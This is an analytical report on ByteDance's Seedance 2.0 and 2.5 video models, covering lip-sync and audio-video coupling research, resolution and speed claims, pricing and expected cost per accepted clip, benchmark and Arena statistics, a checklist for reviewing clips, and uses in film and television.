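The confidence score is a flawed measure of quality, though many papers use it as one. *Seeing Voices* found that background noise and singing lower it even when the timing is good. *Live Avatar* (2025) points out that models can also raise it by exaggerating lip movements. *THEval. Evaluation Framework for Talking Head Video Generation* (2025) compared 17 systems and found that SyncNet's scores correlated negatively with viewers' preferences. Wav2Lip, which was trained against SyncNet, scored at the top but was among the systems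 viewers chose least.

Good timing also doesn't guarantee the right mouth shapes. A mouth that moves at the right moment still looks wrong if the lips don't close for the *p* in "play". Stephen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *PVSync*, built a measure of both timing and shape. They sorted speech sounds into eight groups that look alike on the lips, such as *p*, *b* and *m*. Then they trained a network to place the sound and the picture of each group close together, using matches from different recordings so that the network couldn't rely on a speaker's voice or the room.

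In the main test, 180 people rated 324 clips from 13 systems that generate talking faces. The researchers first corrected any shift in timing, so only the mouth shapes should have mattered. The new measure's ranking of the systems correlated with the human ranking at 0.83, compared with 0.34 for SyncNet's confidence score. In a second test, the new measure found 70% of the half-second excerpts that most raters had rejected, while SyncNet's confidence score found 38%. Both wrongly rejected 16% of the good excerpts.

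Some sounds are hard to check with any such measure. The *k* in "key" has no lip movement of its own, so the mouth mostly shows the neighbouring vowel. "Pat", "bat" and "mat" look almost the same, so matching lips can't prove that a character spoke the right word. *Improving Joint Audio-Video Generation with Cross-Modal Context Learning* (Ma, Lang and colleagues, 2026) therefore also counts the wrong words in an automatic transcript of the speech. The four systems tested got between 4.62% and 17.51% of the words wrong. A Seedance user can do the same check by comparing an automatic transcript with the script.

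Ma and colleagues also compared still portraits with full-body shots of moving people, using the same speech. SyncNet's confidence score fell from 8.47 to 5.96 for Ovi and from 7.67 to 5.47 for LTX-2. The mouth takes up less of the picture in a full-body shot, which may make lip sync harder to generate and to measure. They didn't test Seedance, but the result is another reason to put important lines in close-ups.

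### Does joint generation tie the sound to the picture?

Joint generation allows sound and picture to influence each other, but a clip in which they match doesn't prove that they did. If the prompt asks for an electric guitar, a model could generate the image and the sound of one from the prompt alone, without either influencing the other.

*Beyond Co-Generation* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separated the two explanations by leaving the detail out of the prompts. The researchers asked four openly available models for a person playing "a musical instrument", "a string instrument" or "a guitar", and used similar sets of prompts for animals and speakers. They generated 100 clips from each prompt. One program identified the instrument in the picture, another identified the one in the sound, and the researchers counted how often the two agreed.

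Some agreement occurs by chance. Suppose the picture shows a guitar in 60 of 100 clips and a violin in the other 40, while the sound is a guitar in half of the clips and a violin in half. If the two have no influence on each other, they will still agree in about half of the clips:

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5

The researchers measured this chance level by pairing the picture from one clip with the sound from another. With the vaguest prompts, most of the models did only slightly better than chance. In one clip, cattle on a hillside clucked like chickens, and in another, a zither sounded like a flute.

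The researchers then blocked attention between sound and picture. Agreement fell sharply in LTX-2 and LTX-2.3 but hardly changed in JavisDiT++, which suggests that JavisDiT++ barely used the connection. JavisDiT++ is the only one of the four that processes sound and picture in a single shared network, so a unified design doesn't guarantee that they will influence each other.

The picture also influenced the sound more than the sound influenced the picture. In another experiment, the researchers named the instrument in either the sound prompt or the picture prompt and left the other vague. When only LTX-2.3's sound prompt named the instrument, the picture showed the right one 26% as often as when both prompts named it. When only the picture prompt named it, the sound was right 70% as often.

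Jung and colleagues gave LTX-2.3 extra training to align its internal representations of each clip's sound and picture with each other. With the vaguest prompts, its margin over chance rose from 0.11 to 0.17, but automatic scores for picture and sound quality fell slightly.

The study covers what makes a sound, not when the sound occurs, so a model could fail this test and still time a drumbeat perfectly. The study also didn't test Seedance. ByteDance's high sync scores don't show how much sound and picture influence each other, because they don't separate that influence from the prompt's. A Seedance user can reduce the risk of a mismatch by writing "a woman plays a cello" instead of "a musician plays". This gives sound and picture the same instruction, so they can match even if neither influences the other.

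## Resolution, speed and cost

### The claim of 2K video made 30% faster

In the first days after the release, news sites credited Seedance 2.0 with high resolution and unusual speed. PetaPixel wrote on 9 February 2026 that the model could "reportedly generate 2K video 30% faster than other models". The claim probably came from a CNBC report, on which PetaPixel based the preceding paragraph. Other sites compared the model's speed with that of the previous version of Seedance.

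No published measurement appears to support either version of the claim, which leaves out the clip length, the hardware and the name of the slower model. "30% faster" is also ambiguous. If the slower model takes 100 seconds, it could mean 70 seconds (30% less time) or about 77 seconds (30% more speed).

The 2K figure also conflicts with ByteDance's April technical report, *Seedance 2.0*, which gives the model's native output as 480p and 720p. A 720p frame is 1,280 by 720 pixels, while 2K usually means 2,048 by 1,080 in cinema or 2,560 by 1,440 on computer screens. The latter has four times as many pixels as 720p.

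One possible explanation is that an app enlarged the videos after the model made them. Atlas Cloud, for example, sells a service in which Seedance 2.0 makes the clip at 720p and a separate program, FlashVSR, enlarges it to 1080p or 2K.

### Native output and upscaling

Native resolution is the frame size at which the model generates a video. Upscaling enlarges the finished video with a second program, which usually has only the video's frames to work from.

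If the letters on a shop sign are eight pixels high at 720p, upscaling to 2,560 by 1,440 makes them 16 pixels high, but the program has to estimate the missing detail. It may turn a blurred B that looks like an 8 into a sharp 8. Upscaling works better on edges and simple textures, where errors are harder to notice.

The distinction between native and upscaled resolution isn't always clear. Seedance 1.0 used a refiner to enlarge its 480p video, and ByteDance treated the result as the model's own output. ByteDance hasn't disclosed whether Seedance 2.0 reaches 720p the same way.

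Viewers don't necessarily prefer higher resolution. On Arena, where people choose between two anonymous clips, Seedance 2.0 at 720p led the text-to-video ranking on 8 April with 1,450 points. Google's Veo 3.1 at 1080p came second with 1,371. Another Veo 3.1 entry, without the 1080p label, had 1,369, so the higher resolution seems to have made almost no difference to the votes. Resolution matters more on a cinema screen, or when an editor wants to crop the picture.

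### Larger sizes since April

Services have since added higher resolutions for Seedance 2.0. Cloudflare's page listed settings up to 1080p in June 2026 and included 4K by August. Segmind, a company that hosts AI models, offers the same choice, with 4K at 3,840 by 2,160 pixels. BytePlus sells the model through Amazon's business software store, where an AI-written summary on the page *Dreamina Seedance 2.0* also lists all four resolutions. It isn't clear whether the model generates 1080p and 4K video natively.

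ByteDance has been more explicit about Seedance 2.5. When the company presented the model in June, The Next Web's *ByteDance unveils Seedance 2.5, a 30-second native 4K AI video model* reported that it would generate 4K natively. But 4K wasn't ready for general use when the model came out in July, and an October trial was limited to selected customers. Volcano Engine opened the 4K API to everyone on 16 November, according to 凤凰网's *火山引擎宣布Seedance 2.5 4K API全面开放* (2026) ("Volcano Engine announces full opening of the Seedance 2.5 4K API").

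The 4K version also has 10-bit colour, which allows 1,024 levels each of red, green and blue instead of the usual 256. This reduces banding in smooth areas such as an evening sky and gives editors more room to adjust the colours. ByteDance says it gave this version special training on facial expressions and small movements, so it may differ from the ordinary model in more than resolution.

### Fast, mini and flash

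ByteDance offers two cheaper versions of Seedance 2.0. The Fast version accepts the same kinds of input as the standard model but "trades some quality for speed", according to Cloudflare's *Seedance 2.0 Fast*. It makes video at 480p and 720p.

The mini version followed on 15 June 2026. ByteDance says it is two times faster than Fast with similar quality, according to 钟 (2026) in *成本砍半，字节跳动推出 Seedance 2.0 Mini 视频生成模型* ("Costs halved: ByteDance launches the Seedance 2.0 Mini video model"). The model is meant for high-volume work, such as product videos for online shops.

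Seedance 2.5 has a cheaper version, Flash. 凤凰网's *火山引擎发布Seedance 2.5 flash* (2026) ("Volcano Engine releases Seedance 2.5 flash") reports that ByteDance describes it as twice as fast as Seedance 2.5, close to it in quality and better overall than Seedance 2.0. Flash makes clips of up to 30 seconds at 480p or 720p and accepts ten images, five videos and five audio files. In ByteDance's own comparison of two telescope advertisements made from the same prompt, Flash's put more emphasis on continuous action, while the full model's had better close-ups.

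### How long a clip takes

These speed claims are ratios, but users need actual times to plan their work. The best available figure is from Segmind, where Seedance 2.0 requests took about 260 seconds on average over the 30 days to 13 October 2026. That average includes all the clip lengths and sizes customers requested, so a 15-second clip probably takes longer.

Individual users report similar times. The martial-arts clip in PetaPixel's article took its maker five minutes. The American director Jon Erwin used Seedance 2.0 for a scene on water in his film *Young Washington*, and DoNews's *进剧组、入片场、登银幕* (2026) ("Into the crew, onto the set, up on the screen") puts the time for one version of a shot at about eight minutes. The article is very favourable to ByteDance, but this figure is much less flattering than BytePlus's promise on Amazon of videos "in seconds".

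None of this supports the 30% claim. Seedance 1.0 needed about eight seconds of computing per second of video in ByteDance's own test. Even if every Segmind request had been for a 15-second video, Seedance 2.0 would have averaged 17 seconds per second of video. The comparison is unfair to the newer model, because Seedance 1.0 generated no audio and was timed on known hardware, while Segmind's times may include waiting in a queue.

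### What ByteDance and the resellers charge

ByteDance charges by the token. Segmind's *Seedance 2.0 Pricing* gives the formula:

tokens = width × height × frames per second × seconds / 1,024

The number 1,024 equals 4 × 16 × 16, the factors by which Seedance 1.0 compresses video in time, height and width. A billed token therefore seems to be one position on the compressed grid.

The formula gives 324,000 tokens for a 15-second clip at 1,280 by 720 pixels and 24 frames per second. Volcano Engine's estimate is 308,880, which is exactly the formula's result for a slightly smaller frame of 1,248 by 704. At 46 yuan per million tokens, the price TechNode reported in March, a clip of 308,880 tokens costs 14.2 yuan, or about $2.

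These are the most recent published prices at 720p for requests without an uploaded video:

| Model | Seller | Date | Price per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | Volcano Engine | March 2026 | 0.95 yuan (about $0.14) |
| Seedance 2.0 mini | Volcano Engine | June 2026 | 0.5 yuan |
| Seedance 2.5 flash | Volcano Engine | November 2026 | 0.99 yuan |
| Seedance 2.5 | Volcano Engine | November 2026 | about 1.50 yuan |
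| Seedance 2.5 | BytePlus | undated | $0.23 |
| Seedance 2.0 | Segmind | October 2026 | $0.151 |
| Seedance 2.0 Fast | Segmind | October 2026 | $0.121 |

ByteDance says flash costs about 34% less than Seedance 2.5, and the Volcano Engine price for 2.5 is derived from that figure. Flash costs almost the same as Seedance 2.0, so Volcano Engine customers have little reason to choose the older model unless its results suit the job better. Mini is still the cheapest.

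In spring 2026, the reseller Higgsfield charged $0.30 a second for Seedance 2.0 and $0.24 for Fast, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*. Segmind charged about half that in October, but comparing two different companies doesn't show that prices in general have halved.

Higher-resolution video costs much more. Segmind lists 4K at $1.37 a second, nine times its 720p price for nine times as many pixels. Its separate price page gives a lower 4K rate, which works out at about $0.82 a second. Customers can check the price on one short clip before ordering a series. Volcano Engine's announcement of the Seedance 2.5 4K API gave no price, though a film studio in the October trial told 钛媒体 (TMTPost's Chinese edition) that the price was lower than expected.

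Uploading a reference video makes a clip more expensive, even though the rate per token is lower. CometAPI, a reseller that quotes BytePlus's price list for Seedance 2.5, gives $10.70 per million tokens without video input and $6.40 with it. A five-second clip at 720p costs $1.16 without an uploaded video and between $1.24 and $4.84 with one. The higher prices match the formula if BytePlus also charges for 4 to 30 seconds of uploaded video. Trimming a reference video to the useful part therefore saves money.

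### What an accepted clip costs

A usable clip costs more on average than a single attempt, because users throw many clips away. BytePlus charges only for successful generations, but it counts any generation that produces a file as successful, even if the wrong character speaks.

If a user accepts a share *p* of attempts, and each attempt has the same chance, the average number of attempts is 1/*p*. With a price of *C* per attempt, the expected cost of an accepted clip is

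expected cost = *C* / *p*

At the spring price of $0.30 a second, a 15-second clip costs $4.50. In ByteDance's text-to-video test, 51.23% of the clips scored at least 4 out of 5 for following the prompt. A user who accepted only clips that met that standard would pay about $8.80 per accepted clip ($4.50 / 0.5123), or about $35 for a minute made of four clips. At Segmind's October price, the same minute would cost about $18.

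The true figure is higher because a clip can follow the prompt and still fail in other ways. The shares with at least 4 out of 5 were 67.18% for motion and 62.05% for sound quality. If the three qualities were independent of one another, the share of clips that passed all three would be

0.5123 × 0.6718 × 0.6205 = 0.214

The user would then need almost five attempts per clip. ByteDance's test has three more measures: aesthetics (61.66%), the match between sound and picture (68.30%) and following the prompt's instructions about sound (57.94%). The table shows how the cost changes with the user's standard, again assuming independence:

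| Standard | Share accepted | One minute at $0.30 a second | One minute at $0.151 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 4 for following the prompt | 51% | $35 | $18 |
| At least 4 for the prompt, motion and sound quality | 21% | $84 | $42 |
| At least 4 on all six measures | 5% | $345 | $174 |
| At least 3 on all six measures | 59% | $31 | $15 |

Treating the measures as independent is probably too pessimistic, because a simple scene is likely to do well on several at once and a crowded one badly. ByteDance hasn't published the share of clips that passed every measure together, but for the stricter standard it can't be above 51%, the share that passed for following the prompt alone. At the spring price, a minute of video with at least 4 on every measure therefore probably costs between $35 and $345.

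The last row matters more for many users. Someone who needs usable clips for social media pays about a tenth as much as someone who needs high marks throughout. Either may pay more for a story with recurring characters, because the clips also have to match each other. Someone also has to watch every attempt. At 260 seconds each, the eight or so attempts needed for the $35 minute would take about 34 minutes to generate one after another, although a user can run several at once.

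The same formula shows when a cheaper version saves money. Mini costs half as much as the standard model, so it is cheaper per accepted clip if its acceptance rate is more than half the standard model's. If the standard model's rate is 51%, mini's must be above about 26%. Fast is only 20% cheaper at both Higgsfield and Segmind, so its rate must be above about 41%. ByteDance hasn't published acceptance rates for either version, but a user can estimate them by running the same ten prompts on both.

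The same test applies to Seedance 2.5's higher price. ByteDance claimed in June that the new model follows prompts 20% better. If that raised the acceptance rate from 51% to 61%, each second of accepted video would still cost about a third more than with Seedance 2.0 at Volcano Engine's prices. The longer clips may offset the extra cost by reducing the number of joins needed.

Users can also save money with Seedance 2.5's Draft mode, available since 22 September 2026. They try out a shot at 480p and pay for the full-resolution version only after choosing a draft. ByteDance calculates that this saves 57% on a five-second 1080p clip that takes four attempts. If that figure compares four full clips with four drafts plus one full clip, a draft costs about 18% as much as a full clip, so a user who gets the shot right the first time would pay about 18% more than without a draft.

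Testing a Seedance 2.0 prompt at 480p costs less than half the 720p price at Segmind. But running the same prompt at 720p produces a new clip, which may have faults the 480p clip didn't. If the 480p clip is right, upscaling it may be safer than generating a new one.

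## Judging the output

Published scores can help a user choose a model and estimate how many attempts to pay for, but someone still has to review each clip to decide whether it is good enough.

### Reviewing one clip

The quickest checks come first here, so that a user can drop a hopeless clip early. The examples come from the five-shot music-box story.

1. **Watch the clip once without pausing.** Note anything odd and when it happens. It also helps to show the clip to someone who hasn't read the prompt and ask what happened. If that person thinks the Repairman is selling the box, the story has failed, however good the lamplight looks.
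2. **Check it against the prompt.** Tick off each shot, action and camera movement. Precise instructions make this easier. DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？* ("Tested: which model should you use for AI video?") includes a prompt for a fight in an office. One woman has to knock away a thrown folder with her right hand while the bag on her left arm stays still. A viewer can check both details in seconds, but two viewers may never agree on whether a fight is "intense".
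3. **Go through it frame by frame.** Look at hands, faces and anything a person touches. The key should turn with the Repairman's fingers, not through them, and the lid should keep its hinge. ByteDance lists small deformations, implausible movement and noise in fine detail among the model's remaining faults.
4. **Listen with the picture hidden.** Distorted words, a hum or a change of voice is easier to notice without the picture. Write down the spoken words and compare them with the script. Then play the clip again with the picture and watch only the mouths and the moments when objects touch.
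5. **Compare it with each reference.** Check each file only for its own job, such as the Customer's face and coat or the pattern on the box. A close match can also be a fault. Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *MultiRef-Compass*, describe a model that pasted a reference picture into the scene and others that might turn several views of one person into several people.

What to do next depends on the fault:

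| Fault | Action |
|---|---|
| Bad frames at either end, or a redundant shot | Trim the clip |
| A misspelt sign, or noise in a shot without speech | Repair it in an editing program |
| One wrong object or garment in an otherwise good clip | Ask Seedance to edit it, then review the whole clip again |
| A missing shot, a wrong action, or wrong words from a visible mouth | Generate the clip again |
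| A recognisable person or character used without permission | Reject the clip |

Earlier failures are worth checking before generating a clip again. Different faults in each attempt suggest bad luck, and the same prompt may work next time. If the same fault keeps coming back, the prompt or a reference probably needs to change.

After three failed attempts, it is reasonable to stop retrying and simplify the shot. In ByteDance's text-to-video test, 51% of clips followed the prompt well. If each attempt had that chance of success, all three would fail only about 12% of the time (0.49³), so a shot that fails three times is probably harder than average.

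### ByteDance's overall scores

*Seedance 2.0* gives these results for text-to-video. The usable clips scored at least 3 out of 5 and the satisfactory ones at least 4.

| Measure | Seedance 2.0 | Next-best model | Usable | Satisfactory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 3.75 | Kling 3.0, 3.10 | 97.55% | 67.18% |
| Following the prompt | 3.43 | Sora 2 Pro, 2.81 | 84.97% | 51.23% |
| Aesthetics | 3.67 | Kling 3.0, 3.36 | 96.32% | 61.66% |
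| Sound quality | 3.63 | Seedance 1.5 pro, 2.88 | 93.75% | 62.05% |
| Match between sound and picture | 3.75 | Seedance 1.5 pro, 2.91 | 93.30% | 68.30% |
| Following instructions about sound | 3.56 | Sora 2 Pro, 2.92 | 83.93% | 57.94% |

About 15% of clips were unusable because they didn't follow the prompt, compared with about 2% because of motion. Visual failures were also much less common than prompt failures, so the second step of the review deserves more time than a first impression of the picture.

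The usability rate measures how often a clip is acceptable, so it can hide large improvements in quality. For aesthetics, the older Seedance 1.5 pro had a slightly higher usability rate than 2.0 (96.93%), but only 21.78% of its clips were satisfactory, compared with 61.66% for 2.0.

When given a starting image, Seedance 2.0 scored 3.35 for motion, 3.46 for following the prompt and 3.31 for preserving the image. A rival came closest to it on preserving the image, where 91.37% of Seedance's clips and 90.55% of Kling 3.0's were rated acceptable. However, 38.85% of Seedance's clips were rated satisfactory on this measure, compared with 27.27% of Kling's.

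The summary for reference-to-video uses two scales:

| Measure | Scale | Seedance 2.0 | Kling 3 Omni | Kling O1 | Vidu Q2 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task following | 1–3 | 2.50 | 2.32 | 2.30 | 2.13 |
| Following the prompt | 1–3 | 2.52 | 1.95 | 1.95 | 2.08 |
| Motion | 1–5 | 3.24 | 2.36 | 2.30 | 2.38 |
| Reference alignment | 1–5 | 3.03 | 2.37 | 2.32 | 1.79 |
| Editing consistency | 1–5 | 3.54 | 3.37 | 2.89 | 2.29 |

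On tasks that use references, Seedance 2.0 scored three quarters of the way up the scale for doing the right task but only halfway up for matching the reference. ByteDance publishes no overall usability or satisfaction rates for these tasks, so the text-to-video rates are only a rough guide to how many attempts they will take.

The averages may also cover different sets of tasks. By ByteDance's count, Seedance 2.0 supports 20 of 22 types of reference task, Vidu Q2 Pro 13, Kling O1 10 and Kling 3 Omni 9. ByteDance doesn't explain how it treated unsupported tasks. If it left them out, Seedance's average includes difficult tasks, such as extension, that its rivals' averages don't.

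### How few clips lie behind some scores

ByteDance doesn't publish the number of clips behind each figure, so the counts below are inferred from the decimals where possible. The ranges show where the true rate would probably lie (with 95% confidence) if the clips were a random sample.

| Published figure | Count that fits | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Text-to-video, usable for following the prompt: 84.97% | 277 of 326 | 81% to 88% |
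| Text-to-video, satisfactory for following the prompt: 51.23% | 167 of 326 | 46% to 57% |
| Extension, full marks for task following: 31.82% | 7 of 22 | 16% to 53% |

The first count is fairly reliable because all nine of Seedance 2.0's rates for motion, prompt following and aesthetics are consistent with a total of 326. The extension rate would also fit a multiple such as 14 of 44, which would narrow the range.

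Scores for single categories rest on even fewer clips. For example, the score of 4.21 for motion in clips with edited cuts is consistent with an average over 14 clips with a total of 59 points.

With so few clips, a difference of 0.1 between two models means little. On text-to-video prompts about animals or objects that behave like people, Veo 3.1 scored 3.00 for following the prompt and Seedance 2.0 scored 2.86. These scores are consistent with totals of 21 and 20 points over seven clips, so Veo's lead could come from one point on one clip.

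A rough formula gives the difference that chance alone could easily produce:

margin = 1.96 × *s* × √(2 / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of clips per model and *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the marks vary. Seedance 2.0's published rates for motion imply an *s* of about 0.67. The margin is then about 0.7 points for seven clips, 0.5 for 14 and 0.1 for 326. A lead of 0.1 is borderline in the overall text-to-video scores and could easily be due to chance in a single category. If both models received the same prompts, the true margins may be somewhat smaller.

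Seedance 2.0's overall lead of 0.65 points for motion is much too large to be due to chance. But ByteDance chose the prompts and raters itself, and a larger sample can't correct for any bias in those choices.

### What the Arena votes measure

Arena avoids part of this problem, because ByteDance doesn't choose the voters. The site turns their choices between anonymous clips into a rating for each model, similar to the Elo ratings of chess players. If one model leads another by *d* points, the standard formula gives its chance of winning a vote:

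*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

On 8 April 2026, Seedance 2.0 led Veo 3.1 by 79 points in text-to-video, so voters would be expected to prefer it in about 61% of comparisons. In image-to-video, it led xAI's Grok Imagine by only 29 points, which lowers the expected share to 54%.

The April text-to-video ratings had margins of error of about 15 points each, which puts Seedance's chance of winning a vote against Veo between about 58% and 64%. Arena also gives a "rank spread", the range of places a model could hold given those margins. Seedance's spread of 1 to 1 means that its first place was statistically secure. ByteDance also takes it as a sign of consistent performance "across evaluation dimensions", but the spread can't show that because Arena collects only one overall preference per vote.

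Seedance 2.0 did not keep its lead for long:

| Date in 2026 | First in text-to-video | Second | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Seedance 2.0, 1,450 | Veo 3.1, 1,371 | 61% |
| 12 May | ByteDance, 1,457 | Alibaba, 1,435 | 53% |
| 10 June | Gemini Omni Flash, 1,527 | Seedance 2.0, 1,466 | 59% |

The May figures come from Arena (2026), and the June figures come from a copy of its table on the blog Agentpedia. Google's June result was preliminary, based on 2,649 votes compared with Seedance's 34,319. Seedance lost first place because a newcomer was rated higher, even though its own rating had risen slightly since April.

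A second voting site, Artificial Analysis, ranked the models differently in the spring. According to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 led three of its four video categories. Seedance 2.0 led the fourth, image-to-video with sound, by 14 points, which implies a 52% chance of winning a vote against the second-place model.

Arena's video ranking has kept changing. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) ("Weekly AI model ranking") reported that Alibaba's Wan 3.0 entered it in the top three in the first week of September. By the week of 9 to 15 November, Wan 3.0 was eighth, behind Seedance 2.0 in sixth place and Seedance 2.5 in seventh, according to a later edition. Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash took first place in both text-to-video and image-to-video on 5 November, DoNews reports. Google had just extended that model's clips to 15 seconds and cut its price by 30%, according to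 *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026).

Kling 4.0 opened to all users on 15 October, but IT之家's November summary doesn't include a rank for it. According to the site, Arena lists a new model only after it has enough votes, and models within the margin of error count as tied. So Seedance 2.5's rank just behind 2.0 is not good evidence that the newer model is worse.

These rankings also don't test most of what separates the two versions. Voters compare clips made from a prompt, with or without a starting image. They don't see whether a model copied a camera path from a video, kept the voice in a recording or put the third cut at nine seconds. Arena is most useful for choosing a model for simple requests, where an attractive result is the main aim.

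### An outside test with several references

*MultiRef-Compass*, published in July 2026, covers what Arena leaves out. Zhang and colleagues gave eight models 300 requests, each with three reference inputs. Some requests supplied several views of one person, some combined a person with an object and a place, and others gave several characters different roles in the same event. About 30% of the prompts asked for several shots, and 70% asked for speech.

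Programs measured visual similarity and lip sync. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro judged most of the other qualities from checklists, such as whether the right character had performed an action. It then compared its marks across models and corrected inconsistent ones. These are the results for four of the models:

| Measure | Seedance 2.0 | Kling 3.0 | Gemini Omni | HappyHorse 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
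| Visual similarity to the references (0–1) | 0.610 | 0.616 | 0.597 | 0.595 |
| Each reference in its proper role (1–5) | 4.64 | 4.52 | 4.63 | 4.57 |
| Fine details of the references (1–5) | 4.85 | 4.80 | 4.44 | 4.85 |
| Plausible bodies and objects (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.90 | 3.91 | 3.49 |
| Visual instructions (1–5) | 4.71 | 4.45 | 4.69 | 4.70 |
| Correct spoken words (1–5) | 4.79 | 4.86 | 4.72 | 4.85 |
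| Order of events and shots (1–5) | 4.71 | 4.69 | 4.75 | 4.70 |

Seedance 2.0 came first overall, Gemini Omni second, and two open-source systems last. Wan 2.7 and Vidu Q3-Mix placed in between. Some of the researchers work on Kuaishou's Kling team, so the result is more convincing than a win in ByteDance's own test. A Google model judged the output, but it did not rank Google's video model first.

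Seedance 2.0 came out ahead of a Kling model in both tests, but its lead was larger in ByteDance's. ByteDance's raters put it 0.63 points ahead of Kling 3 Omni for matching a subject to an image. In the outside test, it led Kling 3.0 by 0.12 points for using references in their proper roles and by 0.05 for details, but trailed slightly in visual similarity. Most scores in the outside test are close to the maximum, which leaves little room for a gap. The tests also used different requests and judges, so the scores can't show which estimate is more accurate.

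Four people compared the models' clips in pairs, and their preferences agreed closely with the benchmark's (correlations of 0.90 to 0.96). This supports the benchmark's ranking of the models, but it doesn't show that Seedance's clips are nearly perfect or that a person would also give Seedance's details 4.85 out of 5.

The visual similarity score penalizes models that just paste a reference picture into the clip. A program first compares the people, objects and places in the clip with those in the references. The researchers then multiply the result by a number between 0 and 1 that rates how naturally the reference fits into the scene. For example, a similarity of 0.80 and a naturalness of 0.60 give a score of 0.48.

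Scores fell as the requests became more complicated. Average similarity across the models was 0.693 with several views of one person, 0.589 with mixed references and 0.575 with several characters. Most of the drop was in the scores for people, while those for objects and backgrounds stayed fairly stable. Part of the drop may be measurement error, because faces in group scenes are often small, turned away or partly hidden.

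Lip sync scores have a similar problem. Gemini Omni scored 4.53 and Seedance 2.0 scored 3.17, but the program could judge only clips with steady faces looking at the camera, which left 84 clips from Gemini Omni and 47 from Seedance. This favors models whose speakers stay still, even if a livelier performance looks just as natural.

The speech results are more useful for checking a clip. Seedance 2.0 spoke the requested words correctly in 93.5% of English cases and 91.2% of Chinese ones. When it failed, it sometimes spoke the wrong language and sometimes added words to the script. Kling 3.0 did better in Chinese (97.6%) and slightly worse in English (90.6%).

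Zhang and colleagues report results for Seedance 2.0 and Kling 3.0 on another 50 requests, which included a reference video and a voice recording. Seedance matched the recorded voice more closely than Kling (2.69 versus 1.72), but they conclude that neither model preserves a voice reliably. Kling was better at speaking the right words (4.56 versus 4.00). ByteDance also found voice references difficult in its own test.

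Seedance's scores cover only 282 of the 300 main requests, because safety filters blocked the rest. The scores therefore leave out the 6% of requests that a user would count as failures because they were refused. The researchers also noticed occasional defects in the faces of real people, which they attribute to stricter safety processing. Faces based on photographs therefore deserve a closer look during the frame-by-frame check.

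Other outside tests are less favourable to Seedance 2.0. In Zeng and colleagues' study, Kling 3.0 did better than Seedance on the number and length of shots. OmniDirector's developers found Seedance the least accurate of four systems at copying a camera path.

Press tests come closer to ordinary use, but they use few clips, so they are good for finding faults but not for estimating how often those faults occur. 雷峰网's *实测 Seedance 2.5 vs 可灵 3.0，谁能让我们无痛当上视频导演？* ("Seedance 2.5 vs Kling 3.0: which can painlessly make us video directors?") concluded that the gap between the two models lay in workflow as well as picture quality. DoNews spent 100 yuan on a few test videos, so repeating every prompt many times would be expensive.

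### Seedance in film and television

Professional productions provide a different kind of evidence, because a crew has to fit each clip into a finished scene. *进剧组、入片场、登银幕* gives the most detailed accounts, drawn from a livestream on 16 November 2026 and interviews with directors. It describes no failed shots, so the crews' descriptions of their work are more useful than the article's praise.

The largest documented use is in the Chinese romantic drama *早春晴朗* ("Clear Early Spring"). Seedance generated 918 of its shots, totaling 46 minutes. They include views from car windows, buildings in the background, a sea of clouds, a bonfire and a mudslide.

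That is an average of three seconds per shot, less than the four-second minimum for a Seedance 2.0 clip, so the editors must have trimmed many of the clips or taken several shots from a single clip. The drama is evidence that Seedance can supply short pieces for an editor to assemble, but not that it can tell a long story on its own.

The article names Seedance 2.0 as the model behind the mudslide but gives no version for most of the other shots. In the scene, light moves over a car on a rainy night as mud and stones rush past. Lu Beike, a director who explained the effects on the livestream, said the scene was practically impossible to shoot and that an ordinary television budget would have forced the crew to cut it. The team prepared a conventional version as a backup but chose the generated one.

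The bonfire needed more work by hand. Lighting and filming a real fire takes time, so the crew lit the actors as if a fire were burning, filmed them, and used Seedance only for the flames, which they added afterwards.

For the water scene in *Young Washington*, Jon Erwin's crew dug a pit in Ireland and built a simple set for the actors. Seedance 2.0 generated the river, the spray and the surroundings. In the last two weeks before delivery, Erwin reopened the film to remake many of its effects with the model. The article doesn't say how many versions of each shot he needed.

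The number of attempts is also missing for *早春晴朗*. If 51% of clips had been acceptable, as in ByteDance's test of prompt following, 918 shots would have taken about 1,800 attempts. A television crew also has to match the actors, the light and the neighbouring shots, so the actual number may well be higher.

Seedance 2.5 generated a seal lying on a bed, the best-known effect in another series, *小城良方* ("A Small-Town Remedy"). Quan Hongkun, head of the studio 神力视界, estimated that conventional computer graphics would have taken about six months. His team still had to design the animal and collect footage of real seals to guide its movement, but no longer had to adjust the animation frame by frame.

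The same series needed a wide winter scene, and the real snow and ice weren't good enough. The team generated snow with Seedance and combined it with the live footage. They used the prompt, along with video and still-image references, to make near and distant flakes fall at different speeds. The article doesn't specify which version of Seedance they used for this scene.

The German director Tom Tykwer is using Seedance 2.5 for *火山高校* ("Volcano High School"), a single-take film of 10 to 12 minutes. His crew filmed fewer than ten actors in a real school. The model then changed the colours, rooms and costumes, added an erupting volcano and filled the school with several hundred students. In one passage, it turned three singing actors into about 20 people with different gestures and expressions.

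Tykwer chose this mixture because he values the unplanned moments between real performers. The method also gives the model a continuous performance and camera movement to follow. But Seedance 2.5 makes at most 30 seconds at a time, so a ten-minute film needs at least 20 generated parts. The article doesn't explain how the team hides the joins, which would be the most useful detail for other users.

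There is less evidence from short drama. On 18 October, China's state broadcaster announced *红色密码* ("Red Code") and *峨眉* ("Emei"), two series of short to medium length that will combine live actors with Seedance, with ByteDance's cloud service as a partner in both. The announcement only describes plans, and the article gives no shot counts or production times.
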